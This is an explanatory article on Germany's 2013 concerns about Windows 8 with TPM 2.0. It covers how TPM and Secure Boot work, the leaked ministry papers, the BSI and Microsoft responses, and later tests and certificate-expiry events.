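# Germany's 2013 warnings about Windows 8 and TPM 2.0

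## How TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot work, and what Germany had asked for

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or equivalent firmware, that stores cryptographic keys and records the software a computer has started. Most business laptops already had one by August 2013, when the news site Zeit Online reported on internal German government papers. According to the papers, federal agencies would lose control of their own computers if they used Microsoft's Windows 8 with a new version of the chip, TPM 2.0. The dispute that followed was about who may switch the chip on or off, who holds its passwords, and what it can do for or against the person who bought the computer. German officials had held positions on most of these points for ten years.

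The chip is the hardware part of trusted computing, the industry's term for using such chips and matching software to establish that a computer is running in an expected state. Microsoft, IBM, Compaq, Intel and Hewlett-Packard founded an alliance to standardise it in 1999, according to *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 in Cyber-Sicherheit, Anwendung und Kritik* (Muratovic, 2026). The alliance had to decide unanimously and proved too rigid, so in 2003 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over its work, with a two-thirds majority rule. The TCG has written the TPM specification ever since.

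### What the chip does

A TPM has its own memory, which the rest of the computer can reach only through a fixed set of commands. Because this memory is small, the TPM encrypts most of its keys and stores them on the ordinary disk. The protection of all these keys depends on a few secret random numbers, called seeds, that never leave the TPM. A thief who copies the disk therefore cannot use the encrypted keys on it.

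The record of started software rests on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint; change one bit of the file and the fingerprint comes out different, and nobody has a practical way of building a second file with the same one. Engineers call the taking of such a fingerprint a measurement. Each program in the startup sequence measures the next one before handing over to it, and sends the result to a register in the TPM. The TPM does not simply store the measurement. It applies this rule, which the TCG calls "Extend":

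new value = hash(old value || measurement)

The sign || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. A single register can therefore represent a sequence of any length, and its value depends on both the content and the order of the sequence. Software can extend the startup registers but cannot write a chosen value into them, and a restart resets them.

Take a laptop that starts in three steps, with firmware F, a bootloader B (the small program that loads the operating system) and an operating system kernel K. The register begins at 0 and then runs through these values:

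- R1 = hash(0 || F)
- R2 = hash(R1 || B)
- R3 = hash(R2 || K)

When the owner turns on disk encryption, the TPM seals the disk key to R3, meaning it will release the key only while the register holds that value. Suppose a thief replaces the bootloader with a version, B′, written to copy the disk key. The firmware measures B′ before running it, so the second value becomes R2′ = hash(R1 || B′) and the third becomes R3′ = hash(R2′ || K). Although the kernel is unchanged, R3′ differs from R3, so the TPM does not release the key. Once B′ is running, it can send the TPM any further measurement, but to restore the register to R3 it would need an x for which hash(R2′ || x) equals R3, which is infeasible to find. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, works on this principle, as the Trusted Computing Group (2012) explained when Windows 8 came out. The real sequence has more steps and uses several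 registers.

The result of the comparison is the same whether the owner or a thief changed the bootloader. BitLocker then requires a recovery key, which only delays an owner who has kept it. Still, the mechanism protects an expected state, and somebody has to decide what that state is.

Another computer can also make that decision, through a process called attestation. On request, the TPM signs its current register values, and the remote computer checks the signature and compares the values with its own list. The TPM uses the signing key only on data it has produced itself, so malicious software cannot get it to sign a forged report. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the architecture document for TPM 2.0, sets out the principle that a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report it accurately. A company can use attestation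 to keep unpatched laptops off its network, and a film service could use it to turn away customers who have altered their own software. Attestation also poses a privacy risk, because every TPM has a unique endorsement key that could link a person's activities across services. The TCG's remedy is an intermediary that certifies separate signing keys without revealing which chip they belong to.

All of this depends on roots of trust, which the Trusted Computing Group defines as components that users must trust "because misbehavior is not detectable". Users can't inspect these components themselves, so they rely on expert evaluation and a certificate from the manufacturer. That may be good enough for a private buyer, but a government that worries about foreign intelligence services has more reason to ask who did the evaluating.

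### Secure Boot and its four key stores

Secure Boot is separate from the TPM, though the German debate often confused them. It is part of UEFI, the firmware that replaced the older BIOS in PCs, and it works without a TPM. The TPM records what starts but does not block it. Secure Boot checks a bootloader's cryptographic signature before the firmware starts it, and blocks the bootloader if it has no accepted signature. Four stores of keys in the firmware determine which signatures it accepts. The table follows *SUSIv8* (2014), a study of Secure Boot under Windows 8 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which advises the government and the public on computer security.

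| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | A single key, usually the PC manufacturer's | The holder of that key, or a person at the machine if the firmware menu allows it |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | One or more keys, for instance Microsoft's | The holder of the platform key |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes of trusted code, for instance Microsoft's certificate for Windows | The holder of any key exchange key |
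| Forbidden list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of compromised or malicious code | The holder of any key exchange key |

On a typical new PC, the manufacturer holds the platform key, which is at the top of this hierarchy. Microsoft is one level below and can add entries to both the permitted and forbidden lists. The forbidden list is meant to block bootloaders found to be faulty, so a new entry can stop one that worked the day before. The BSI concluded that the manufacturer's choice of permitted programs restricts the owner's choice of operating system.

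How much Secure Boot restricts a PC's owner depends on whether the owner can add keys or switch it off. Microsoft required Secure Boot on every PC carrying the Windows 8 logo, but its published rules for ordinary PCs with Intel-type processors also required manufacturers to let users install their own keys and switch Secure Boot off. The rules gave users of tablets with ARM processors neither option. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a non-profit that campaigns for software which anyone may use, study and modify, did not want to rely on the concession for ordinary PCs. The FSFE's *Secure Boot* (June 2012) pointed out that the rules were part of private contracts between Microsoft and each manufacturer, and that Microsoft could change them at any time without telling the public. That is a fair description of the legal position, but it doesn't show how likely such a change was. The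 BSI later tested on real PCs what owners could do.

### From TPM 1.2 to TPM 2.0

The TPM version in use in 2013 was 1.2, which the international standards bodies had adopted as ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification*. It had one tree of keys and one administrator, called the owner, with one password. The chip did little until somebody activated it and took ownership, and an owner who switched off the key tree switched off the whole TPM. In 2004 an IBM consultant told the German news site Golem that the owner could choose whether to activate the TPM. *Trusted Computing 2004* (Weis and Bogk, 2004), a critical talk from the hacker association Chaos Computer Club and the research group cryptolabs, quotes the interview.

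TPM 2.0 splits the single administrator role into three. The platform firmware, which the PC manufacturer supplies, has an authorisation called platformAuth. The owner, meaning a company's IT department or a private user, has ownerAuth. A privacy administrator, often the same person as the owner, has endorsementAuth and controls use of the endorsement key. Each role has its own key tree, which can be switched on or off separately.

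Under the 2.0 specification, the firmware has "overall control of the TPM" and of whether the other two can use it. At every startup, the TPM turns on the firmware's tree and clears its password. The firmware runs before the operating system and can set a new password that no one else knows. With this password, called platformAuth, it can turn off the other trees, reconfigure the registers, and replace the seeds from which the owner's keys are derived. The owner can turn off the owner's tree, but the firmware can still use the TPM, and the manufacturer decides whether there is any way to stop that.

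The Trusted Computing Group gives practical reasons for letting manufacturers rely on the TPM. Firmware manages things like temperature, where a mistake can destroy a computer or even set it on fire, so a manufacturer may want the machine to accept only approved firmware updates. Checking an update takes cryptography, and using the TPM's existing cryptographic functions saves money. Under TPM 1.2, firmware developers could not rely on the chip because the owner might have left it off. These are sensible engineering reasons, but if the manufacturer can always count on the chip, the owner has no guaranteed way to switch it off, which was Germany's complaint.

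Under the specification, however, none of the three administrators gains access to users' keys or data by virtue of the role. Firmware can make the owner's keys useless by replacing a seed, but doing so does not reveal them. As specified, TPM 2.0 therefore moves control away from the owner but does not contain a backdoor, meaning a hidden or uncontrollable way in for somebody else. A given chip may not follow the specification, and the Trusted Computing Group's text used here is the 2019 revision, published six years after the dispute.

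Press accounts in 2013 were imprecise about the design of TPM 2.0 but more accurate about its everyday use. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* described the problem as control of the TPM by the operating system, and therefore by Microsoft. The specification gives the firmware more authority than the operating system, but it also defines "owner" as a role held by whoever sets the password. The Trusted Computing Group advertised in 2012 that Windows Server 2012 provisioned and managed the TPM automatically, so Microsoft's software could act as owner without anyone making a decision.

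The TPM was optional in Windows 8, but from 2015 any PC certified for Windows 8.1 would need TPM 2.0, according to 3DCenter (2013), a German hardware site citing ZDNet. Citing the German publisher Heise, the site added that the specification had the TPM switched on by default but left device makers to decide whether it could be switched off. The claim that TPM 2.0 allowed no opt-out therefore went beyond the specification. Microsoft's certification rule bound only manufacturers that wanted the Windows logo, but 3DCenter noted that hardly any finished PC came without it. The site suggested that the federal government specify "without TPM 2.0" in its tenders.

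### What Germany had asked for

The BSI set up a project group on the subject on 1 August 2002, with 17 staff. Microsoft was then planning Palladium, a protected environment inside Windows that would build on the TPM, and opposition members of parliament wanted to know what it would mean for Germany. The government replied in April 2003, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003), that full control over all security mechanisms and interfaces was an indispensable condition for using Palladium in the federal administration. The administration would also have to verify the necessary software itself. The government said manufacturers should build hardware and software so that only the user had complete control. It also saw a danger that an outside authority could dictate how people handled documents, which would permit far-reaching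 censorship.

When asked whether mostly foreign companies might gain control over German systems, the government said it currently had no factual grounds for such a fear. It added that it knew US companies dominated the alliance behind the TPM and few German firms belonged to it, and that it would keep watching.

The Interior Ministry drew up more detailed demands at the end of 2003 with the BSI, the data protection commissioner and the Economics Ministry, according to Xin's 2005 student slides, *Trusted Computing Group (TCG) Teil 1*. The demands became known in 2004 as the German government's comments on the TCG, and a commentator at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society went through the English version point by point that May. Two of the points matter most for the later dispute.

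The ministries wanted the chip to generate every key that cannot leave it, including the endorsement key. A manufacturer that generates such a key and loads it into the chip can keep a copy, and so can anyone with access to the manufacturer's records. The ministries also wanted a way to deactivate the TPM in hardware, which would work even if the software were unreliable.

The ministries' third demand, in a passage that Weis and Bogk quote, was for the security functions to be gathered in a separate chip, because mixing them into the processor or chipset would make the system opaque and hard to examine. Their caution had some basis, since the TCG had conceded in a June 2003 reply to the Chaos Computer Club, which Weis and Bogk also quote, that one could not entirely rule out a manufacturer building a TPM that departed from the specification and gave access to stored keys. Contrary to the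 ministries' demand, the TPM 2.0 specification expressly allows a TPM that runs as code on the main processor, in a protected mode.

The remaining comments included requests for a way to move keys to another machine and for free TCG membership for non-commercial projects, as well as a warning against using trusted computing to shut out competitors. The industry partly met some of them. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society noted that version 1.2 already offered on-chip key generation "to some extent", along with a way to attest without revealing which chip was involved. In June 2004 the TCG opened a free membership programme, which required a confidentiality agreement and gave members no vote.

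The ministries asked for the power to switch the TPM off, but did not address whether an owner should be able to make it report something false. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had proposed this more radical idea. His "owner override" would let an owner who was physically at the computer make the TPM attest to any state the owner chose. A film service could then no longer tell an altered computer from an unaltered one. IBM objected that a bank's customers would also be unable to check the bank's machine.

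Eight years later, on 19 November 2012, the Interior Ministry published a white paper on trusted computing and Secure Boot. By then Windows 8 was on sale and the TCG was at work on TPM 2.0. The government was not against the technology. It supported better platform security in industry, public administration and private use, as MajorGeeks' *German government advocates security in the hands of users* (2012) relayed, and it attached conditions, which FSFE (2012) quoted at length the day after publication:

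- Owners must have complete control of all the trusted computing security systems in their devices, and be able to manage and monitor them.
- Handing this control to a third party requires the owner's "conscious and informed consent".
- Manufacturers must deliver devices with these systems switched off, so that the owner opts in.
- The owner must be able to switch them off again later, without harm to hardware and software that does not use trusted computing.

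The FSFE had campaigned for much the same demands, so it had an interest in presenting the paper as a success, but the wording of the conditions is the government's. The last condition protects only functions unrelated to trusted computing, so it would still be met if disk encryption that depends on the TPM stopped working.

The TPM 2.0 specification conflicts most plainly with Germany's request that the chip be delivered switched off, because it requires the chip to be on from the start. Whether the chip can be turned off later might depend on the manufacturer. Germany's request for complete owner control is also hard to reconcile with firmware that has higher privileges than the owner, unless the owner controls the firmware too, which very few PC buyers do.

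The government could not enforce these conditions through the white paper. *German government issues white paper on secure boot* (mkerrisk, 2012), on the Linux news site LWN, described it as "in essence a non-binding call to manufacturers", though a significant one because it came from a major national government. The government's main influence over manufacturers was its own purchasing, and the FSFE's German coordinator, Matthias Kirschner, urged it to apply the conditions whenever it bought new hardware. On 17 July 2013, a month before the Zeit Online report, Kirschner (2013) wrote to the consumer protection minister, Ilse Aigner, that no manufacturer had yet reacted to the paper and that, from the outside, the FSFE could see no activity by the ministry either.

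## What the leaked papers said, and how the BSI and Microsoft answered

On the afternoon of 20 August 2013, Zeit Online published an article by Patrick Beuth, an editor on its digital desk, with a headline meaning "Federal government warns against Windows 8". Beuth had obtained internal government papers and quoted from them. Zeit Online later changed the text, but the forum user ^rooker kept a copy of the original version's first page, out of two, in *Die Zeit about Windows8*.

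### The papers and what Beuth made of them

Beuth's best evidence was an early 2012 paper from the Federal Ministry of Economics. It argued that the administration would lose full authority over its own information technology, so that the security goals of confidentiality and integrity were "no longer assured". This, it said, could considerably affect the security of federal computers. The paper concluded that trusted computing "in this form" was not acceptable for the federal administration or for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telephone networks.

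Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read data, and integrity means that nobody can alter data or software unnoticed. The officials did not need evidence that anyone had done either to reach their verdict, because an agency that does not control its machines cannot guarantee confidentiality or integrity, even if nobody ever exploits that lack of control.

The paper dates from early 2012, more than a year before Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to reveal the agency's surveillance programmes in June 2013. His disclosures therefore could not have prompted the ministry's objection. Windows 8 was not yet on sale and the TCG had not finished TPM 2.0, so the officials were judging a plan, and their words "in this form" allowed for the possibility that it would change.

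Beuth quoted only fragments of a second paper, and chimpsgotagun (2013) posted a machine translation of them on a security forum in *Win8's Trusted Computing a backdoor for Microsoft to your computer?* According to this paper, the administration already could not use Windows 8 and its successors with TPM 2.0. Windows 7 could "be operated safely until 2020", after which the administration would have to find something else. Microsoft planned to stop issuing security updates for Windows 7 in 2020, which probably explains the date.

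Beuth gave three reasons why users would lose control. The new TPM would be active the first time anyone switched the computer on, so buyers could no longer opt in. Nobody could fully deactivate it afterwards. And the operating system would have supreme authority over the chip, which would put Microsoft in charge of it on a Windows PC. He expected practically every ordinary Windows computer to work this way by 2015.

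The article then went a good deal further than the quotations. The table separates its main claims by the support Beuth gave for them.

| Claim in the article | Support |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality and integrity are no longer assured | Quotation from the 2012 ministry paper |
| The technology "in this form" is not acceptable for federal agencies | Quotation from the 2012 ministry paper |
| Windows 7 is safe until 2020; Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 is already unusable | Fragments of a second paper |
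| The chip is on from the start, has no full opt-out and answers to the operating system | Beuth's own account of the new standard |
| Windows 8 contains a backdoor that nobody can close | Attributed to federal experts, without a quotation |
| Microsoft, and through it the NSA, could control any such computer remotely | Beuth's inference |

The fifth claim caused most of the trouble. Beuth wrote that the government's IT experts believed Windows 8 contained a backdoor, and the introduction under the headline also attributed a warning about "a backdoor for the NSA" to them. But none of the sentences he quoted from the ministry paper mentions a backdoor, remote control or the NSA. He made the connection himself on his second page, writing that after Snowden it took little imagination to see Windows 8 and TPM 2.0 as a backdoor waiting for the NSA to open it.

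Beuth pointed to updates as a means of remote control, since users cannot fully tell what an update does to their machine. That is true, but Microsoft could already change any Windows PC that accepted its updates, with or without a TPM. He also suggested that Microsoft could in theory stop every word processor except its own Word from running on Windows 8. Windows would have to do the blocking, not the TPM, though attestation could make such a rule harder to evade. That is roughly what Beuth meant when he called trusted computing a way of enforcing digital rights management, the technical restrictions that publishers put on copying. This concern about control is real, but it is quite different from an intelligence agency controlling a ministry's computers.

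English-language critics challenged the espionage claim. Tom's Guide's *Is the National Security Agency using Microsoft's Trusted Computing initiative to spy* objected that neither the newspaper nor the memo offered any proof that the NSA was spying on Windows users, or would. Trent (2013), in *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?*, accused Beuth of "huge leaps of imagination". The critics were right about espionage, but the ministry's own complaint was about losing authority over the machines, and its merits don't depend on the NSA.

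German officials tried to influence TPM 2.0 while the TCG was writing it, but failed. Beuth wrote that others had more success. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of his article, someone at one of the last meetings between the TCG and interested parties remarked, "The NSA agrees". Beuth did not identify the speaker or explain what the NSA had agreed to. The NSA is also responsible for protecting American government computers, so it had a legitimate reason to take an interest in the standard, and the remark is consistent with either a sound design or a sabotaged one.

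### Weis and the keys made outside the chip

Beuth's main outside expert was Rüdiger Weis, a cryptographer at the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin (the shared name is a coincidence). Weis had publicly criticised trusted computing since at least 2004. He told Zeit Online that the new systems were open to attack on at least three levels, and that one had to assume the NSA could compromise them. He called the TPM "a dream" for the NSA, as translated in Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013).

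Weis (2015) later explained the reasoning in *Kryptographie, Open Source und Gesellschaft*. The TPM contains a secret key that the computer's owner can neither read nor replace. The manufacturer generates this key outside the chip and loads it during production, when every key is easy to copy. Governments have repeatedly pressed manufacturers to build in backdoors, so a law might force a chip maker to hand over copies and keep quiet about it. If the chip maker is in China, it is out of the NSA's reach, but the buyer faces the same risk from the Chinese government.

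This is a better argument than the one in Beuth's headline, because it requires no flaw in the TPM's design and the owner could not notice the copying. The German ministries had seen the same danger a decade earlier. Weis showed that a manufacturer could keep copies, but had no evidence that one did.

A thief with a copy of this endorsement key could pass off another machine as this one and send false reports in its name. The thief could not decrypt the disk with that key alone, because the disk key depends on a different seed. Under the TPM 2.0 specification, the chip generates a new value for that seed when the owner clears the chip. A manufacturer that wanted to read the owner's files would therefore have to tamper with more than the endorsement key.

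Weis cited a precedent for distrusting a standard the NSA had approved. In June 2006, he wrote, researchers had found signs of manipulation in a random number generator adopted by the American standards institute NIST, and after Snowden's disclosures he regarded an NSA backdoor in it as confirmed. The case shows that the agency was willing to corrupt a published standard. That is a good reason to have independent cryptographers examine TPM 2.0, though we can't infer from it what they would find.

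Weis wanted to keep trusted keys but have someone other than Microsoft hold them. He proposed the Federal Network Agency, Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, for public bodies, and a charitable foundation outside the United States for everyone else. He also quoted Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, who had said of Microsoft's plans in 2003 that "you need to hold the keys to your own computer".

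### The BSI's statement of 21 August

The BSI responded the next day. It denied that it was warning the public, German companies or the federal administration against using Windows 8, but said it saw "some critical aspects" in certain situations where Windows 8 ran on hardware with a TPM 2.0.

The denial was narrower than it looked. The BSI quoted Beuth's sentence that experts in the Economics Ministry, the administration and the BSI itself were warning German agencies against the new generation of trusted computing. It then denied a warning about Windows 8, which is not the same because Windows 8 also ran on computers without a TPM 2.0. The BSI did not dispute that the ministry paper was genuine.

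The BSI then conceded that Windows 8 with a TPM could well improve security for people who cannot or do not want to secure their own computers and who trust the manufacturer to provide and maintain a safe system. It called this a legitimate use, provided the manufacturer was open about the design's restrictions and their possible consequences.

In a sentence that made headlines, the BSI then said that using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 came with "a loss of control" over both the operating system and the hardware. It said this created new risks for users, and especially for the federal administration and critical infrastructure.

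The BSI then described two such risks, accidental failure and sabotage, neither of which involved spying. A mistake by the hardware maker, the operating system maker or the owner could leave a computer unable to run. In the worst case, both the hardware and the operating system would be permanently unusable, which the BSI considered unacceptable for the administration and for anyone else. It added that third parties could use the same new mechanisms for sabotage. These examples were mostly about availability, meaning that a system works when people need it. The ministry's officials had written about confidentiality and integrity, the other two goals that security specialists usually name.

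The BSI gave no technical details, so it is hard to judge how likely such a failure was. A mistaken entry on Secure Boot's forbidden list could stop a computer from starting, but that would not involve the TPM, and the damage would not normally be permanent. The possibility of sabotage is easier to follow, because if an error can lock a machine, somebody could cause that error on purpose, though the BSI did not say who. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* read the passage as being about attackers exploiting weaknesses in general, and noted that the German government had never claimed there was a backdoor.

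The BSI said that people can use hardware and operating systems responsibly only if they have complete control over their information technology, which includes deliberately opting in and being able to opt out later. It referred readers to the 2012 white paper for details. It also said that users should be free to run other operating systems and applications. The BSI said it was still talking to the TCG and the manufacturers to find suitable solutions for the administration, which implies that it did not yet have one.

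Free software supporters argued for days about whether this was a warning, in a thread that Chris (2013) had opened on the FSFE's German mailing list. Bernhard Reiter, whose company sometimes worked for the BSI, held that pointing out a risk is a kind of warning, but a much more limited one than the press had reported. He thought the criticism was serious, and most effective when people applied it precisely. Michael Kesper replied that the passage about trusting users immediately took the warning back, because it implied that all was well for anyone who trusted Microsoft and the PC maker. Kirschner, of the FSFE, suspected that the article had put the BSI under considerable pressure. On the forum where the original article survives, ^rooker complained that an agency that took its own principles seriously would have to question proprietary software altogether.

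Reiter's reading fits the text best. The BSI had two kinds of user in mind. A household with nobody to manage its computer may be safer if Microsoft does it, but handing over that control can harm a ministry, which has its own administrators and secrets to keep from foreign governments.

Much of the coverage lost this distinction, overstating either the BSI's warning or its approval. Wolf Street's *LEAKED* (2013), an American finance blog's version of the story, drew more than 44,000 readers within days. The follow-up, Wolf Street's *German Gov. CONFIRMS*, claimed that the BSI had warned the federal administration not to use Windows 8 with TPM 2.0, but the BSI's statement contained no such warning. It also named the NSA and "possibly the Chinese" as potential saboteurs, though the BSI had named none. Trent wrote that the BSI had promised the right settings would "guarantee a huge security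 gain", when it had mentioned only a possible gain for some users. Infosecurity Magazine credited TPM 2.0 with providing a safe solution, though the BSI had only described what trusting users believe about their manufacturer.

### Microsoft and the TCG defend the design

Microsoft declined to comment on the BSI's statement, according to Reuters' *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency* (2013). But it sent reporters a defence of TPM 2.0, which Redmondmag printed at length. The company called the chip a key part of a "fundamental bet on trustworthy hardware", and said it had designed the new version to be on by default because of what it had learned from TPM 1.2.

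Microsoft's main argument was that most users keep the default settings. If they had to turn the TPM on themselves, most wouldn't, and they would be less secure and more likely to have their privacy violated. Microsoft called government policies that led to this result "ill-advised", clearly referring to demands like Germany's that the TPM be opt-in.

This is a strong case for private buyers, and the BSI had granted much of it. It is weaker for a federal agency, where the IT department chooses the settings for thousands of machines and can switch on a security function if it wants one. But Microsoft's objection has force against Germany's white paper, in which the government had asked for the opt-in on all devices, including those of people who would never find the setting.

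Microsoft also denied that users lacked control. It said PC makers could turn off the TPM on machines with Intel-type processors, so customers could buy computers with the chip disabled, though they would lose the security features that depend on it. This answered Beuth's claim that the chip could not be turned off, but it left the decision to the manufacturer. A government placing a large order could insist on disabled chips, while somebody buying one laptop in a shop had to take what was there. The BSI had asked that users be able to change their minds later, which a choice at the time of purchase did not provide.

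Microsoft said that users could clear the TPM and let another operating system take ownership of it, and that several systems, including Linux, could use many of its functions at the same time. This answers the fear that the chip would permanently tie a PC to Windows. Microsoft did not address Secure Boot in its reply, which, unlike the TPM, can prevent another system from starting.

Beuth had included Microsoft's position in his article and concluded from it that if federal IT staff could not find affordable computers with the TPM disabled, they would probably have to follow the city of Munich and switch to Linux. Munich had spent ten years moving its administration from Windows and expected to finish in late 2013. The blog post *Windows 8 ist ein inakzeptables Sicherheitsrisiko* (2013) scoffed at the idea that the federal government would do the same, and cited a 2011 newspaper report that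 Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle had ended his own ministry's Linux project.

Microsoft also denied giving the US government backdoor access through its software, and said it answered only specific legal demands for data. Redmondmag noted that Snowden's documents had just shown Microsoft to be the first company to join PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting data from internet services. This made German officials less likely to believe the denial, although PRISM concerned data held on companies' own servers and so was not evidence of a way into Windows PCs.

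The TCG would not discuss the BSI's specific claims with Reuters. It told Redmondmag that companies and governments around the world had contributed to the specifications over many years, and that outside evaluators had certified some TPMs. It said the specifications did not determine which applications could run, and that Google's Chromebook laptops used a TPM with an open-source operating system. It also said opt-in and opt-out "have always been included in the TPM specifications". This is only partly true for TPM 2.0, because the firmware can keep using the chip after the owner has opted out.

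### The injunction and the new headline

By the morning of 28 August, Zeit Online had replaced the article with a short notice, which Kirschner (2013) copied to the FSFE's list. In it, Zeit Online said that Microsoft had obtained a preliminary injunction, that it was contesting the injunction, and that it could not distribute the article until the court decided. The next day Kirschner posted a link to an archived copy so that readers could judge for themselves whether the injunction was justified.

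A preliminary injunction is a fast, temporary order and does not settle the facts. Michael Stehmann, a lawyer on the list, explained that courts usually give very short reasons for one and often just refer to the claimant's application. He added that anyone could ask the court for a copy, but would first have to know which court it was, because German press cases could be heard by many different courts.

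Zeit Online later restored the article with changes. The new headline translates as "Federal agencies see risks in the use of Windows 8". The new introduction said that government experts had seen a security problem for public agencies in Microsoft's plans. It no longer called Windows 8 an unacceptable security risk or trusted computing a backdoor for the NSA. GameStar, a German games magazine, wrote in 2021 that Microsoft had successfully defended itself in court and obtained a change to the text.

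The new wording was close to what the BSI itself had published on 21 August. The claim removed from the introduction was the one Beuth had not supported with a quotation. It is not clear which court issued the injunction, which sentences it prohibited and whether they included that claim, or whether the case ended in a judgment or a settlement.

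## Did owners lose control? Tests and events since 2013

When Zeit Online published its article, the BSI already had an interim report, dated a week earlier (13 August 2013), on how Secure Boot behaved on real laptops. The finished study, SUSIv8, tested what owners could change. Later events tested the other disputed points: whether a vendor can stop a machine, whether a foreign government can get into it, and whether a German chip would be safer.

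### Switching the functions off and replacing the keys

The BSI tested four laptops, from HP, Dell, Lenovo and Medion. All four came with Secure Boot on and let the owner switch it off. The owner could also delete the manufacturer's platform key, which allows changes to the other key stores, and then install new keys. Some setup menus were more helpful than others.

| Laptop | Importing a single certificate through the setup menu | Other findings |
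|---|---|---|
| HP Spectre XT Pro | Not possible | HP held a key exchange key alongside Microsoft's |
| Dell Latitude 3330 | Possible, from a USB stick | The platform key would expire in July 2014 |
| Lenovo ThinkPad Twist | Not possible | The firmware refused bootloaders that the owner had allowed by hash |
| Medion Akoya S4613 | The menu entries existed but seemed to do nothing | None that limited the owner |

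Owners of the HP, Lenovo and Medion laptops needed separate software to install their own keys. The testers had to write four patches to make it work on these laptops under Linux. A ministry's IT department could manage this, but few private buyers could.

The study also tried five operating systems on each of the four laptops, and none of the laptops limited its owner to Windows. Windows 8 Pro, Ubuntu 13.04 and Fedora 19 installed and ran with Secure Boot on. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6.4 and Debian 7.1.0 did not support Secure Boot, so the testers installed them with it off and then adapted them, with fairly little effort, to run with it on.

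The Linux systems did depend on Microsoft, however. They started through Shim, a small open-source bootloader that Microsoft had signed and that checks and starts the system's own bootloader. A Linux supplier could instead have asked every PC maker to install its key, but the BSI observed that apparently only Microsoft had the market power to achieve this. Microsoft's rules also let manufacturers leave out the certificate needed to verify its signatures on other companies' software, though all four laptops had it.

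The BSI then described how to run Windows 8 and Debian side by side without letting either supplier change the key stores. The owner installs a new platform key and a new key exchange key, and leaves Microsoft's certificate for Windows on the allowed list. Windows still starts, but Microsoft can no longer add anything to the allowed or forbidden list. For Secure Boot, this gives the owner nearly the complete control demanded in the 2012 white paper.

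Using their own keys is a lot of work for owners, who have to protect the private keys, sign new software promptly and block old versions that have known flaws. The BSI thought this made sense only for systems that need especially strong protection. It rated using other people's keys as no effort, with a moderate security gain at best. Owners who used their own keys to check the bootloader, the kernel and its modules could expect a high gain, but only with high effort.

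The study tested Secure Boot on only four laptops and left out the ARM tablets on which Microsoft's rules prevented owners from turning it off. It didn't test the TPM, so it can't confirm or refute Beuth's claim that nobody could fully deactivate the new chip.

The BSI's *SiSyPHuS Win10*, a later project on Windows 10, examined TPM 2.0. The testers successfully set the chip's owner password from Linux, and Windows 10 did not overwrite it. But the Windows menus had no field for entering that password, so users could not use them to run the commands it protects. The BSI explained that Windows does not trust a TPM if another operating system has taken ownership of it. In May 2022, the BSI published a follow-up on a newer edition, Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2019, and found no significant change in how Windows handled the chip.

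Microsoft's 2013 assurance that another system could take over the TPM was therefore true, but an owner who tried this and went back to Windows could not manage the chip normally, because Windows had not set it up.

Windows 11 reduced the owner's choice further because it requires a TPM 2.0. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Muratovic cites Microsoft's figure of about 1.4 billion active Windows devices worldwide. Customers who buy a PC with the chip disabled, as Microsoft suggested in 2013, now have to give up the current version of Windows. Some organisations have more time because Microsoft supports the LTSC 2019 edition until 2029.

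The white paper called for owners to be able to switch trusted computing off without harming software that does not use it. A word processor does not need a TPM, but the supported version of Windows it runs on now does. Beuth was therefore largely right about the outcome for ordinary users, although the cause was Microsoft's requirements for Windows, not a ban in the specification on switching the chip off.

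### Whether a vendor can stop a machine

The TPM cannot shut down a computer on an outsider's command. The BSI describes it as a passive device that executes the commands it receives and returns data. It can withhold the disk key, but only after something else has changed the startup sequence. A vendor that wanted to stop a PC would do so through a system update or Secure Boot's lists.

SUSIv8 had named two dangers of relying on a bootloader signed by Microsoft. Microsoft can revoke the signature, and the bootloader no longer starts once an update carries the revocation into the firmware. The signature also expires, after which the firmware may reject it. The BSI added that even an authorised update stops the machine if it is not correctly signed, and that automatic distribution could spread the mistake to many computers.

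The Dell laptop's platform key was valid only until 17 July 2014, so the testers set the clock to a later date to test the effect of expiry. They saw no change in how the laptop started and concluded that the firmware was probably ignoring the expiry date.

The same question came up on a far larger scale in 2026, when the Secure Boot certificates Microsoft had issued in 2011 began to expire. According to Microsoft staff answering administrators' questions, the certificate that authorises changes to the lists expired on 24 June and the one for other companies' bootloaders on 27 June. The certificate for Windows itself followed on 19 October. *Attention*, a post on the German IT blog BornCity, had warned that machines using Secure Boot would no longer start if they had not received an update by then.

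That did not happen. In February, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had explained that PCs without the replacement certificates issued in 2023 would start and run normally and still get ordinary Windows updates, but would no longer receive fixes for the startup process or new entries for the forbidden list. Five days after the last deadline, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported that all four 2011 certificates had expired and that PCs without the new ones still started but got no more startup patches.

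These owners will face more problems over time. If somebody finds a flaw in a signed bootloader next year, a PC that cannot update its forbidden list will still accept that bootloader. Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* reports Microsoft's warning that some drivers, other software and newer versions of Windows may eventually fail to load on such machines.

Installing the replacements caused more immediate trouble than the expiry. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft paused the new certificates for certain PCs in July 2026 because of faults in their firmware. Some firmware overwrote the whole list of accepted certificates instead of adding to it. With the old certificate gone, the firmware rejected the Windows bootloader and the computer did not start. Other machines got stuck at the BitLocker recovery screen.

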